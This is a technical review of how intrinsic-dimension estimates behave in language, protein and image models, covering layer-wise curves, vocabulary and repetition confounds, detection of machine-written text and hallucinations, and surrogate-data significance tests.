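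Subtracting the mean makes the full formula longer. The mean includes every sample, so subtracting it reintroduces comparisons of a sample with itself, and correcting for these requires sets of up to four different samples. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased averages is not exactly unbiased. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, this bias was visible only in very small samples.

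The test on Llama 3 separated the two possible sources of bias, having too few sentences and having too few units. Chun and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the sentences and compared four versions of the ratio. Correcting only for the limited number of sentences worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for a limited number of units worked as badly as no correction, as expected when all 4,096 units are available. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected ratio could not have exceeded 47 in any layer.

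The formula DN/(D + N) assumes vectors of similar length. Massive activations violate this assumption, so the formula estimates the bias poorly when a few tokens dominate the variance. The corrected estimator doesn't need that assumption, but it does need independent samples, and successive layers, tokens and checkpoints are not independent. In a random walk, two different positions share all the steps up to the earlier one, so leaving out comparisons of a position with itself changes the estimate very little, and the participation ratio of a long walk stays near 2.5.

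## The rise and fall of estimated dimension across layers

Researchers use nearest-neighbour estimates mostly for comparisons, often between the layers of a single network. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to image-recognition networks and found a "hunchback" curve, in which the estimate rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output. Other groups have since found similar curves in networks that process proteins, speech and text. Researchers now dispute whether the dimension itself rises and falls, and what the curve means if it doesn't.

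### The curve in proteins and images

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers. ESM-2 models fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and iGPT models predict the next pixel of an image. For each of 25,299 proteins and 90,000 images, the team averaged the vectors over all positions. They then ran TwoNN on a random quarter of the data, where the estimates depended least on sample size.

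| Model | Parameters | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 20 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 25 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 32 |
| iGPT | 76 million | 25 |
| iGPT | 455 million | 28 |
| iGPT | 1.4 billion | 32 |

After its peak, the ESM-2 estimate dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers and climbed again near the output. In iGPT the estimate dropped only to about 22, and in the two larger models it then rose to a second, lower peak. Having too few samples biases high estimates downward more than low ones, so if anything it flattens the peak. It would not create such a curve if the dimension were the same in every layer.

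The rise and fall in estimated dimension across layers comes from training, since the curve was flat in the untrained models. During training, the early peak formed before the low region that follows it in later layers.

Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations in the layers where estimated dimension was low. In those layers of ESM-2, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. In the largest iGPT, the share of an image's nearest neighbours in the same category was also highest near the layer with the lowest estimated dimension, at 35%.

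### The abstraction phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B, which all have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, divided them into sets of 10,000, and ran GRIDE on the last token's activations at each layer.

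The estimated dimensions were in the tens. In four of the models, the phase of high estimated dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues interpret this phase as the point where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input.

Part of their evidence comes from probes, small networks trained to read a property of the text from the activations. As the estimated dimension rose, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or the particular words in it. Probes for swapped words, reversed clauses and out-of-place nouns or verbs reached or approached their best accuracy during the peak. So did simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments, and their accuracy stayed high in later layers.

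This timing is weak evidence in four models, because the high phase covers nearly half of the layers and many things that develop midway would fall inside it. OPT is more informative because its peak is shorter and comes later, and its probes also reached their best accuracy later.

The team also compared neighbours between layers, using a measure called information imbalance. For each passage, they found the nearest neighbour in one layer and looked up its rank by distance in another. They averaged the ranks and scaled the result so that 0 means one layer predicts the other's neighbours and 1 means it doesn't predict them at all. Most passages that were neighbours at the peak were not neighbours in the first layer. Between different models, however, the peak layers often scored below 0.1, meaning that one model's nearest neighbour had an average rank below 500 out of 10,000 in the other.

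Better language models also tended to have earlier peaks. The correlation between the start of the peak and the model's prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The height of the peak was more weakly correlated with prediction error, at −0.46 (p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 points, one for each of five models on each of three collections of text, so the points are not independent. With five independent points, only a perfect rank correlation would reach the usual 5% level of significance.

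The disagreement with the protein and image results may come partly from the methods, as Cheng, Doimo and colleagues suggest. A trained probe can use one informative direction and ignore the rest, whereas nearest neighbours depend on all directions. A layer that spread its variance over many directions could therefore score well with probes and badly with nearest neighbours. In a preliminary test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Valeriani and colleagues used nearest neighbours and again found sentiment most clearly at a low point in estimated dimension, about 30% of the way through the layers.

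### A theorem against the rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer at all. Their proof uses the fact that most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor L:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

Every point within r/L of x therefore lands within r of f(x), so the ball of radius r around f(x) holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r/L around x. If the share of the data in the input ball shrinks in proportion to r^d, with L affecting only the constant of proportionality, the share in the output ball cannot shrink any faster, so the output has at most d dimensions.

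Linear layers, the usual activation functions and normalisation all satisfy the condition. Standard attention satisfies it only when its inputs are bounded, but most current models keep them bounded by normalising the vectors just before attention.

In convolutional image networks, each layer's full set of activations is a function of the previous layer's full set, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The estimate rises anyway, even when Schulte and Rügamer compute it separately for images of one category.

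### Why the last token escapes the theorem

Studies of language models usually follow only the last token. Its activation at one layer is not a function of its activation at the previous layer alone, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and each starts with one varying number, a for the first and b for the last. The last token's vector is (b, 0), so it varies in one dimension across texts. An attention head then copies a into the vector's second coordinate, giving (b, a), which varies in two dimensions. Joining both tokens' vectors gives (a, 0, b, 0) before the copy and (a, 0, b, a) after it. This joint vector varies in two dimensions in both cases, and the copy increases the distance between any two texts by at most a factor of √2.

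The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence, and the last token's dimension can rise until it reaches that limit. Schulte and Rügamer mention that the last token depends on earlier ones, but they still describe the rise in language models as a violation of their theorem, which doesn't follow. The theorem also doesn't rule out a rise in the dimension of averages over positions, such as those in the protein study, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next.

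Their own tests on vision transformers include a clear counterexample. The classification token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension is zero. Attention then adds information about the image, which makes the token vary from image to image, so its true dimension can only stay the same or rise.

### Zero dimensions in every layer

Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument that does cover the last token. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible texts, and a model can produce only countably many vectors at each layer. If one of those vectors has positive probability, every ball centered on it contains at least that probability, however small the ball. The share of data in the ball therefore levels off as the ball shrinks, so the dimension is zero.

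This is correct, and it rules out the literal claim that the activations a model can produce fill a smooth surface. But it gives a dimension of zero for every layer, so it doesn't explain why the estimates differ between layers. It also depends on vanishingly small distances, which no estimator uses. For example, the pixels of a screen are a finite set with dimension zero, but at distances much larger than a pixel, the number of neighbours grows as it would on a two-dimensional sheet.

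Schulte and Rügamer exempt images from this argument because pixel values approximate continuous light. The distinction is reasonable for the definition, but it makes little difference to the estimates, which in both cases depend on distances between a limited number of separate points.

At these larger distances, a Lipschitz map can raise the measured dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if one coordinate of the data is much larger than the others, the measured dimension is one. For example, if 500 points are scattered over a strip 10,000 units long and one unit wide, TwoNN gives about 1. If a network layer then shrinks the length to one unit, the points fill a square and the estimate becomes about 2, although no distance has increased and the true dimension was always two. The early rise in a network could come from removing such an imbalance.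 The estimate does not always rise, and in that paper's convolutional networks, which were trained on artificial data, it fell steadily with depth.

### What pushes the estimate up

Schulte and Rügamer recorded the last token's activations for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what drives the curve in language models. The GRIDE estimate rose in all three, mainly in the early layers. The number of coordinates cannot explain the rise, because it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between prompts also changed little with depth. It stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

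The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the nearest neighbours moved away by about as much as the 32nd and 64th. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimate fell. The vectors also grew longer in a similar pattern, which Schulte and Rügamer consider very likely to be the driving force.

Growth in length cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimators use only ratios of distances. Take a text whose two nearest neighbours are 10 and 12 units away, and apply the TwoNN formula to that one ratio:

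| Change to the distances | New distances | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 12 | 5.5 |
| Multiply both by 10 | 100 and 120 | 5.5 |
| Add 300 to each squared distance | 20.0 and 21.1 | 19 |

The last row describes a layer that adds a new component to every text. This component is at right angles to the old ones and differs by about the same amount between any two texts, as happens when a component is spread over many independent directions. The arithmetic is the same as for noise, but the added component may be information that the model needs.

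A later layer can lower the estimate again without removing anything. If it adds a component that varies along only a few directions, some pairs of texts will move much farther apart than others. For example, adding 100 to the first squared distance in the last row and 250 to the second would bring the estimate back down to about 6.

This mechanism fits the residual stream. Before the first layer, two passages that end in the same token have the same or nearly the same last vector. Attention then adds information about the rest of each passage, which moves these vectors apart. That would raise the estimated dimension in the early layers and explain why neighbours at the peak were not neighbours at the start.

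But adding context is not enough by itself to raise the estimate. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into passages. A shuffled passage has just as many earlier tokens for attention to draw on, in a less predictable order, yet the estimate stayed low at every layer. They chose the neighbourhood scale separately for real and shuffled text, and the two scales matched in only three of the 15 pairs. Halving or doubling the scale hardly changed the curves for real text, so the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the gap between real and shuffled text.

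Their explanation is that the network expands the dimension only when it has meaningful language to process. A more mundane possibility is that the network makes little use of a nonsensical context, so the activations stay clustered by final token. Clusters can make the estimate very low, as in the earlier example of groups of 50 points. Repeating the comparison on passages that all end in the same token would help distinguish these explanations.

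### The match with entropy

Schulte and Rügamer also computed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues at each layer. If p_i is the explained variance of component i, the entropy is

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

S is zero when all the variance lies along one direction and log k when k directions share it equally, so e^S measures the effective number of linear directions, much as the participation ratio does. For the four-point arch in the first section, e^S is 2.3 and the participation ratio is 1.9.

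In all three language models, the entropy rose in the early layers and fell in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer call this pattern strikingly similar to that of the dimension estimate. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed the same resemblance. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the dimension curve describes how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions at each layer.

The suggestion fits the fact that nearest-neighbour estimates depend heavily on the participation ratio in sparse samples. But a resemblance between two curves doesn't establish the cause, and it can depend on which measure of spread a researcher chooses. In their study of brain activity, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello plotted the participation ratio for Pythia-6.9B and found that it generally increased with depth, while the GRIDE estimate rose and fell.

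One reason may be that a single high-variance direction can lower the participation ratio. Suppose one direction has 90% of the variance and 100 others have 0.1% each. The participation ratio is 1.2, and e^S is 2.2. If the large direction comes from a few outlying texts, ordinary neighbours hardly differ along it, and a nearest-neighbour estimate will mostly reflect the other 100. Entropy and nearest-neighbour estimates can therefore disagree too, so the close match observed in these models is not mathematically guaranteed.

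### Predicting brain activity

Defenders of the curve can argue that it predicts things its critics have not explained, such as which layers best predict brain activity. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of six language models and three speech models, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the brain's response and measured the map's accuracy on held-out recordings.

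The layer that best predicted the brain scans was within two layers of the peak in estimated dimension in every model except OPT-13B, where it was four layers away in a 40-layer model. The correlation across layers between estimated dimension and prediction accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94 in five of the six language models, and 0.33 in the sixth, Pythia-160M. A layer's ability to predict the next word was less useful for identifying the best layer, because in the language models it kept improving up to the last layer, well after the brain predictions had peaked.

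Two quantities that rise and fall smoothly across layers can easily have a high correlation, even if nothing else connects them. For example, if one follows a parabola that peaks halfway through the network and the other follows a parabola of the same shape that peaks 40% of the way through, their correlation is 0.79. The residual stream also makes neighbouring layers similar, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations.

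The differences between model families are harder to dismiss, because a general tendency to peak in the middle layers would not produce them. The dimension peak comes 63–75% of the way through the three OPT models and 33–50% of the way through the three Pythia models. The best layers for predicting the scans differ in the same way, at 67–73% in OPT and 33–50% in Pythia. This pattern agrees with the late peak and late probe results in OPT-6.7B, but the comparison covers only two families.

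The result doesn't depend on measuring nonlinear dimension, however. For one of the three people, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also report correlations for two linear counts:

| Measure of dimension | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

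Counting the components needed for 99% of the variance works about as well as GRIDE. This supports the view that the useful information is in how variance is spread over linear directions, although the linear counts predicted semantic probe performance poorly. The participation ratio fails in Pythia-6.9B, the model where it does not follow the hump.

To go beyond correlation, the team trained the speech model WavLM further so that its ninth layer predicted the brain scans better. The layer's estimated dimension rose, and a probe recovered word meanings from it more accurately. In a second experiment, they trained the same layer to match the activations of Llama-3-8B. The brain predictions and the probe's accuracy again improved, but the estimated dimension did not rise. So a better match with the brain does not require a higher estimate.

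High estimated dimension isn't sufficient for accurate predictions of the scans either. In the second experiment, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello assigned random vectors to words and passed them through a random nonlinear transformation, adjusting the number of outputs to raise the estimated dimension. Accuracy on the scans levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, even with estimates above 150, while the best layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with lower estimates. They conclude that high dimension is probably a by-product of learning rich features of language.

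On that account, the estimate can be useful whether or not it measures dimension. A researcher choosing a layer for a classifier or a brain-prediction study only needs the peak to be at the right layer, and the evidence from OPT and Pythia suggests that it often is. Entropy or a count of components might work as well, and both are easier to interpret. Whether the estimate measures dimension matters more when someone treats the height of the peak as a number of features, or compares heights between models whose variance is spread differently.

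### Taking the number literally

Many recent papers still treat the curve as a measurement of dimension. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello describe their estimate as the number of possibly curved axes that support the feature space. They also cite work by Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues (2025) and Marco Baroni and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the dimension shows when and where models build complex linguistic features. These interpretations would mostly hold even if the estimate were not called a dimension, because they depend more on where it is high than on its exact value.

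Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, needs the dimension itself. The paper assumes that at each layer all the activations a model can produce lie on a smooth, connected surface of dimension k. As support, it cites estimates of 1–3% of the number of coordinates in six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It then derives a lower limit on how much meaning is lost when a model has to express a continuous state with one of N tokens:

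D ≥ c_k (V/N)^(2/k)

where V is the volume of the surface and c_k is a constant that depends on k.

The assumption doesn't determine k. A model with a limited context can process only finitely many texts, so its activations at any layer are finitely many points, and a smooth closed curve can pass through all of them. That curve satisfies the assumption with k = 1. Ruling it out would require a choice about how sharply to let the surface bend or what smallest distance matters, and k would then depend on that choice. The exponent in Mabrok's formula is 2 when k = 1 and 0.1 when k = 20, so the limit has no definite value without that choice.

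## Comparing the dimension of different kinds of text

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show that comparing dimension estimates between two kinds of text can mislead even when the model, the sample size and the neighbourhood scale stay the same. A researcher who doubts the absolute value of an estimate might still trust such a comparison.

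Osman and colleagues recorded the last token's activation in Qwen3-8B for 10,000 texts that ended in a noun and 10,000 that ended in a preposition. They estimated the dimension of each set with GRIDE, comparing the distances to each point's 64th and 128th neighbours (k = 128). The estimate was higher for nouns at nearly every layer. This may reflect the variety of final words rather than richer meanings, because the noun texts ended in more than 2,600 different words and the preposition texts in only about 43. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 texts for each word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

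### Counting the texts for each word

Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts each to isolate the effect of vocabulary. Each excerpt had three full sentences and a fourth that stopped at a noun. The number of distinct final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the datasets, while the preceding text always varied. They ran GRIDE at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512, on eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

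At every scale the estimates fell into two groups. With few distinct nouns the estimates were low, and adding nouns lowered them further. With many distinct nouns they were high, and adding nouns raised them until they levelled off.

The explanation starts from the fact that a word's vectors in different contexts usually lie closer to one another than to the vectors of other words. If N texts end in n distinct words, all equally common, each word has a cluster of

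m = N/n

points. Any point has only m − 1 others in its own cluster. Its kth neighbour must therefore belong to a different word once k reaches m, which happens when n reaches N/k.

With 10,000 texts and k = 128, that threshold is about 78 words. GRIDE's nearer neighbour, the 64th, must also belong to a different word once there are about 156 words. Below 78 words, both neighbours can come from the same cluster, and the estimate describes how one word's vector changes with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Above 156 words, both neighbours come from other clusters, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged, which they call the global regime. Between 78 and 156 words, GRIDE compares a distance within a cluster with a distance to another cluster.

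The rule has no adjustable constants. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and rose where the rule predicted. The transition came at the same place in all eight models, and also when they used the MLE or a mixture of word classes.

The original comparison had about 233 texts for each of its 43 prepositions, more than the 128 neighbours used in the estimate, so the preposition estimate was local and described the contexts of single prepositions. It had only about four texts for each of its 2,600 nouns, so the noun estimate was global and described the noun vocabulary.

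This calculation assumes all the words in a class are equally common, which they aren't in ordinary text. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If the words in each class followed this law, about 79% of the preposition texts would have at least 128 others ending in the same word, but so would about a third of the noun texts, so the noun estimate would mix the two regimes.

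The matched comparison uses 400 texts per word, so it is local for both classes. It suggests that a preposition's vector varies in more directions across contexts than a noun's does, but it doesn't show which class is more varied as a whole. Taking 43 words from each class with 60 texts per word could test this, because the 64th and 128th neighbours would both have to come from other words.

### Why more nouns can lower the estimate

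Osman and colleagues conjecture that the local estimate is higher with fewer nouns because each noun then has more texts, which reveal more of its variation across contexts. The size of the neighbourhood relative to the cluster offers another explanation. Suppose each noun's vectors form a bell-shaped cloud with a true dimension of 50. At k = 128, GRIDE should give roughly:

| Distinct nouns | Texts per noun | Share of the cluster inside the neighbourhood | Estimate |
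|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 26 |
| 25 | 400 | 32% | 14 |
| 50 | 200 | 64% | 10 |

The estimate falls by more than half even though the contexts vary in exactly the same way. So two local estimates are comparable only if the number of texts per word also matches, as in the second noun–preposition comparison.

### When neighbours stop sharing a word

The counting rule determines when a neighbour must belong to another word, but it doesn't guarantee that closer neighbours share the same word. Osman and colleagues therefore measured what fraction of each point's nearest m − 1 neighbours shared its final word. If the clusters were perfectly separate, all of them would. Nearly all did in the early and middle layers, but the fraction fell in the last layers, to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the datasets with the most varied vocabulary.

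That is still far above the share of roughly 1/n expected by chance. But it means a late-layer estimate can be partly global well before k reaches m.

The weakening can also create a false peak. In datasets near the transition, the estimate started low and rose sharply in the last layers, which someone could mistake for a late stage of processing. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to the change of regime. The gap between clusters probably keeps the estimate low, as in the earlier example of groups of 50 points, until the gap narrows in the last layers. The broad peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the change of regime doesn't explain it.

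### Parts of speech and sentence structure

Other comparisons of word classes face the same problem. In an earlier study cited by Osman and colleagues, Lucia Domenichelli and two co-authors found higher dimensions for open-class words, such as nouns and verbs, than for closed-class words, such as prepositions and pronouns. They noted that the classes also differed in lexical diversity but did not test diversity separately. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which used a different measure of dimension, had already found that dimension grew less between the first layer and the last for word classes with more unique words.

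Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, compared word classes within single documents. They used four models and 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words, and drew each word's neighbours from the whole document. The estimates for closed-class words rose and fell earlier than those for open-class words. The researchers suggest that the model first expands a closed-class word's representation to allow for many possible grammatical relations, then compresses it once the relation is settled.

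Using the same documents for every class keeps document length and the pool of neighbours the same. But Vallisa and colleagues do not report matching the classes for how often words repeat, and their estimator adapts its neighbourhood size to the data. A document of 1,200 words might contain "the" 70 times and most of its nouns once or twice. The estimates for determiners could then describe the contexts of one word, while those for nouns describe many words. Comparing determiners with nouns that occur equally often in the same document would show how much of the difference in timing remains.

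Vallisa and colleagues also trained a classifier on how each token's dimension and neighbours changed across layers. It distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they shuffled each token's features. They conclude that local geometry encodes a word's grammatical role independently of the word's identity. But "the" is also repeated more often than most nouns, so a useful baseline would be a classifier trained only on how often each word occurs in the document.

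Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, avoided most of these problems by building pairs of sentences. In one set, the two sentences in a pair differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses, as in "Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering". Both conditions therefore had the same sentence length, other words, sample size and scale. The final verb came from a list of 65, so each set of 10,000 sentences had about 154 per verb. They used TwoNN (k = 2), so the estimates for both conditions were probably local in most layers.

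The four-clause sentences joined by "that" had a higher estimated dimension from around the middle layers onwards in all six models. Differences in vocabulary or repetition cannot explain this. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

It is less certain what the gap measures. In a chain of clauses joined by "that", the last verb may depend more on the earlier clauses, so its vector may carry more information about them. That would be a real effect of grammar, but a higher estimate need not mean that the sentence is more complex for the model. For example, sentences with a clause in the middle, which people find harder, had higher estimates in early layers, but in four of the six models the order reversed in later layers. Baroni and colleagues also used only the two-neighbour scale, so it is unknown whether the differences would persist in larger neighbourhoods.

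Their comparison of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences had looser controls. The two sentences in each pair had the same ending but different nouns before it. Each set had only 2,176 sentences. The ambiguous sentences usually had a slightly higher estimated dimension, which could partly reflect the choice of nouns.

Domenichelli and colleagues studied individual excerpts, using statistical controls instead of matched pairs. At middle layers, excerpts with more common nouns had lower dimension estimates in all three models, and excerpts with more pronouns had higher estimates in two. Removing token frequency from the predictors made almost no difference. The number of tokens mattered most in early layers.

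The excerpts ended at sentence boundaries, so the last token was presumably a full stop in most of them and is unlikely to explain the difference in dimension. The reference set and scale were also the same for every excerpt, but the subject matter varied. Technical passages may form a tighter cluster than stories do, and with 1,000 neighbours the estimate could reflect that clustering.

### Machine-written text

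Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, proposed dimension as a way to recognise machine-written text. They treated each text of about 300 tokens as a separate cloud, with one point per token, using vectors from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They then measured how the shortest network of lines connecting the points grows as more points join it. If n points fill d dimensions, the total length grows in proportion to

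n^(1 − 1/d)

English texts written by people mostly had a dimension of 9 to 10, and texts written by language models about 8. This gap reflects a small difference in how fast the network grows with the number of points. Doubling the number of points makes the network 86% longer when d = 9.5 and 83% longer when d = 8.

Repetition can easily produce a difference of this size. If a token repeats an earlier word, its vector will probably lie close to that word's vector and add little length. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that texts made of one repeated token had the lowest dimension and texts made of random tokens had the highest.

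The detector did find a real average difference between human and machine texts. When Tulchinskii and colleagues allowed it to misclassify 1% of human texts, it detected 25% of texts from GPT-2, 28% from OPT-13B and 40% from GPT-3.5. Paraphrasing the machine texts did not reduce these rates. The human and machine texts came from the same domains and went through the same estimation procedure, but the study doesn't report matching them for repetition or vocabulary.

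One of its tests suggests that vocabulary matters. The detector wrongly flagged 26% of essays by non-native speakers of English as machine-written, compared with less than 1% of essays by native speakers. After GPT-4 improved the non-native speakers' essays, the rate fell to 7.7%.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, examined the same measure on a much larger collection. With RoBERTa, the measure's correlation reached 0.71 with lexical diversity and was −0.61 with the share of repeated content words. They also found that a token tends to be closer to its nearest neighbour when that neighbour is another copy of the same token.

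Their most direct evidence about repetition comes from misspelled text. They replaced about a fifth of the letters with lookalike characters. In one version, every occurrence of a word received the same misspelling, which preserved repetition. In the other, each occurrence received its own misspelling, which broke much of the repetition up. The median dimensions were:

| Text | RoBERTa | Gemma | Qwen |
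|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.11 | 8.69 | 8.11 |
| Same misspelling each time | 6.54 | 8.90 | 8.87 |
| New misspelling each time | 7.91 | 9.47 | 9.83 |

Breaking up the repetition raised the estimate with RoBERTa by 1.4, nearly as much as the gap of about 1.5 between human and machine text. Garbled words are unusual input, so the effect in normal text may be smaller.

Genre can shift the estimate as much as whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Tulchinskii and colleagues found nearly equal values for Wikipedia articles, fiction and answers to questions, but Pedashenko and colleagues later found averages of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical sources and 9 to 10.5 for opinion, forum posts and fiction. The order of the genres was nearly the same with all three embedding models. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore tend to misclassify scientific writing by people as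 machine text.

The estimated dimension of generated text also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Pedashenko and colleagues generated texts from 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures. At low temperatures, the base version of Qwen3-8B repeated itself heavily, and its texts had low dimension. The estimate rose quickly as the temperature increased to 0.8 and the repetition decreased. The version trained to follow instructions repeated itself less, and its estimate rose more slowly and steadily. Tulchinskii and colleagues also found that high-temperature text can have a higher estimated dimension than human text.

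Dimension estimates are also less reliable for short texts. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts of fewer than 150 tokens because the estimates varied too much, and *Short-PHD* (2025) adds off-topic content to short texts before estimating their dimension.

It is still unknown whether human and machine texts would differ in dimension if they had the same length, genre and amount of repetition. How well the result applies to current models is also unclear. A survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), lists GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and OPT-13B as the generators behind the original finding. Pedashenko and colleagues note that the gap has shrunk for newer generators.

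### Hallucinated answers

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) report the opposite difference for hallucinations, with higher estimates for wrong answers than for right ones. They gave two Llama 2 models 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and recorded the last token's activation for each answer. They estimated a separate dimension for each answer from its 500 nearest neighbours, using a corrected version of the MLE.

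For the smaller model, without examples in the prompt, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen right one about 75% of the time. The best competing method, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, scored 69% on the same comparison. The estimate is therefore useful for detecting errors, regardless of what it measures.

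The score may not measure local dimension. Five hundred neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and detection worked best when the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset. Detection worked nearly as well when the neighbours were answers to questions from a different collection. The score may instead reflect how unusual an answer is compared with all the others.

An unusual answer can get a high estimate because it is almost equally far from everything else. In a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in many directions, a point about 1.4 times as far from the centre as usual should get an estimate roughly 16% higher, although the dimension is the same everywhere. If an answer's distance from the dataset's average detected errors equally well, the dimension estimate would add nothing to that simple baseline.

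Yin and colleagues also estimated dimension separately for right and wrong answers, using 1,000 samples. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, TwoNN gave 10.1 for right answers and 15.5 for wrong ones. Sample size and scale matched, but the final tokens may have differed. At k = 2, the estimate changes from local to global at about 500 distinct final tokens. If the right answers had fewer than that and the wrong answers had more, 10.1 would be a local dimension and 15.5 a global one.

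Answer length is also a concern because it affects the labels. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. In the usual form of this score, if the reference is "Paris", the answer "It was the city of Paris" gets 0.29 and counts as wrong. They report similar results with other ways of judging correctness, but do not report a comparison of right and wrong answers with the same length and final token.

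## Tests that separate structure from artifact

A researcher can compare wrong answers with right answers of the same length, but a single path through a model's layers has no natural comparison. The researcher has to generate surrogate data, which are artificial data that keep chosen properties of the real data but lack the structure in question.

The calculation is simple. The researcher computes the same number, such as explained variance, for the real data and for B surrogates. If b surrogates score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

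(b + 1)/(B + 1)

Adding one counts the real data as a member of the set, so 19 surrogates are enough to reach the 5% level and 999 are enough to reach 0.1%. Without the added one, the p-value can be zero, and it would stay zero after any correction for multiple tests.

Deciding what the surrogates should keep is harder. They need to keep the property that causes the artifact and remove the structure that the researcher claims. If they lack that property, the real data will show a stronger effect than the surrogates even when the effect is entirely an artifact. The test also cannot detect the claimed structure if the surrogates keep it.

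### Why shuffling the order fails

Shuffling is the easiest way to make surrogates, but it tests only whether the observations are independent. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* remarks that independence is not an interesting hypothesis for most time series. A random walk easily fails this test. Separately shuffling each coordinate of a 32-point random walk in 4,096 dimensions reduces the variance explained by the first two principal components from 76% to about 7%. Shuffling whole rows does not help, because it leaves the principal components unchanged.

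The same mistake may have misled researchers who study attention. In their experiments, people watch two places on a screen for a faint target. A flash draws their attention, and the target follows after a variable delay. The researchers compute accuracy at each delay and look for peaks in the frequency spectrum of that series. Many found peaks at roughly 3 to 8 cycles per second and concluded that attention switches rhythmically between objects. To test the peaks, they shuffled the delays among the trials.

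In 2022, Geoffrey Brookshire argued that this procedure makes ordinary drift look like rhythm. Shuffled data have about the same variance at every frequency, whereas slowly drifting accuracy has more variance at low frequencies. If each value keeps half of the previous value's deviation from the average, the lowest frequencies have up to three times as much variance as in shuffled data, even without any rhythm. Researchers usually remove the straight-line trend first, which reduces the variance at the very lowest frequencies and can leave a peak just above them.

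In Brookshire's simulations, shuffle tests detected a "rhythm" in more than 40% of experiments in which the underlying accuracy followed a random walk. Brookshire also reanalysed 23 series from four published studies, 11 of which had shown significant rhythms, by comparing them with surrogates from an autoregressive model. Each value in such a model is a fraction of the previous one plus noise, so the surrogates drifted but had no regular rhythm. None of the 23 series differed significantly from the surrogates.

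Some of the researchers who had introduced the shuffling method replied in *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*. Re, Tosato and colleagues accept that rejecting "no temporal structure" does not establish a rhythm. But they object that Brookshire drew one random walk per experiment and used it for every trial and participant, which makes it a fixed pattern instead of noise. When they gave each trial its own walk, false positives fell to around 5%. They also found that the autoregressive test missed more than half of the rhythms they simulated at 4 cycles per second.

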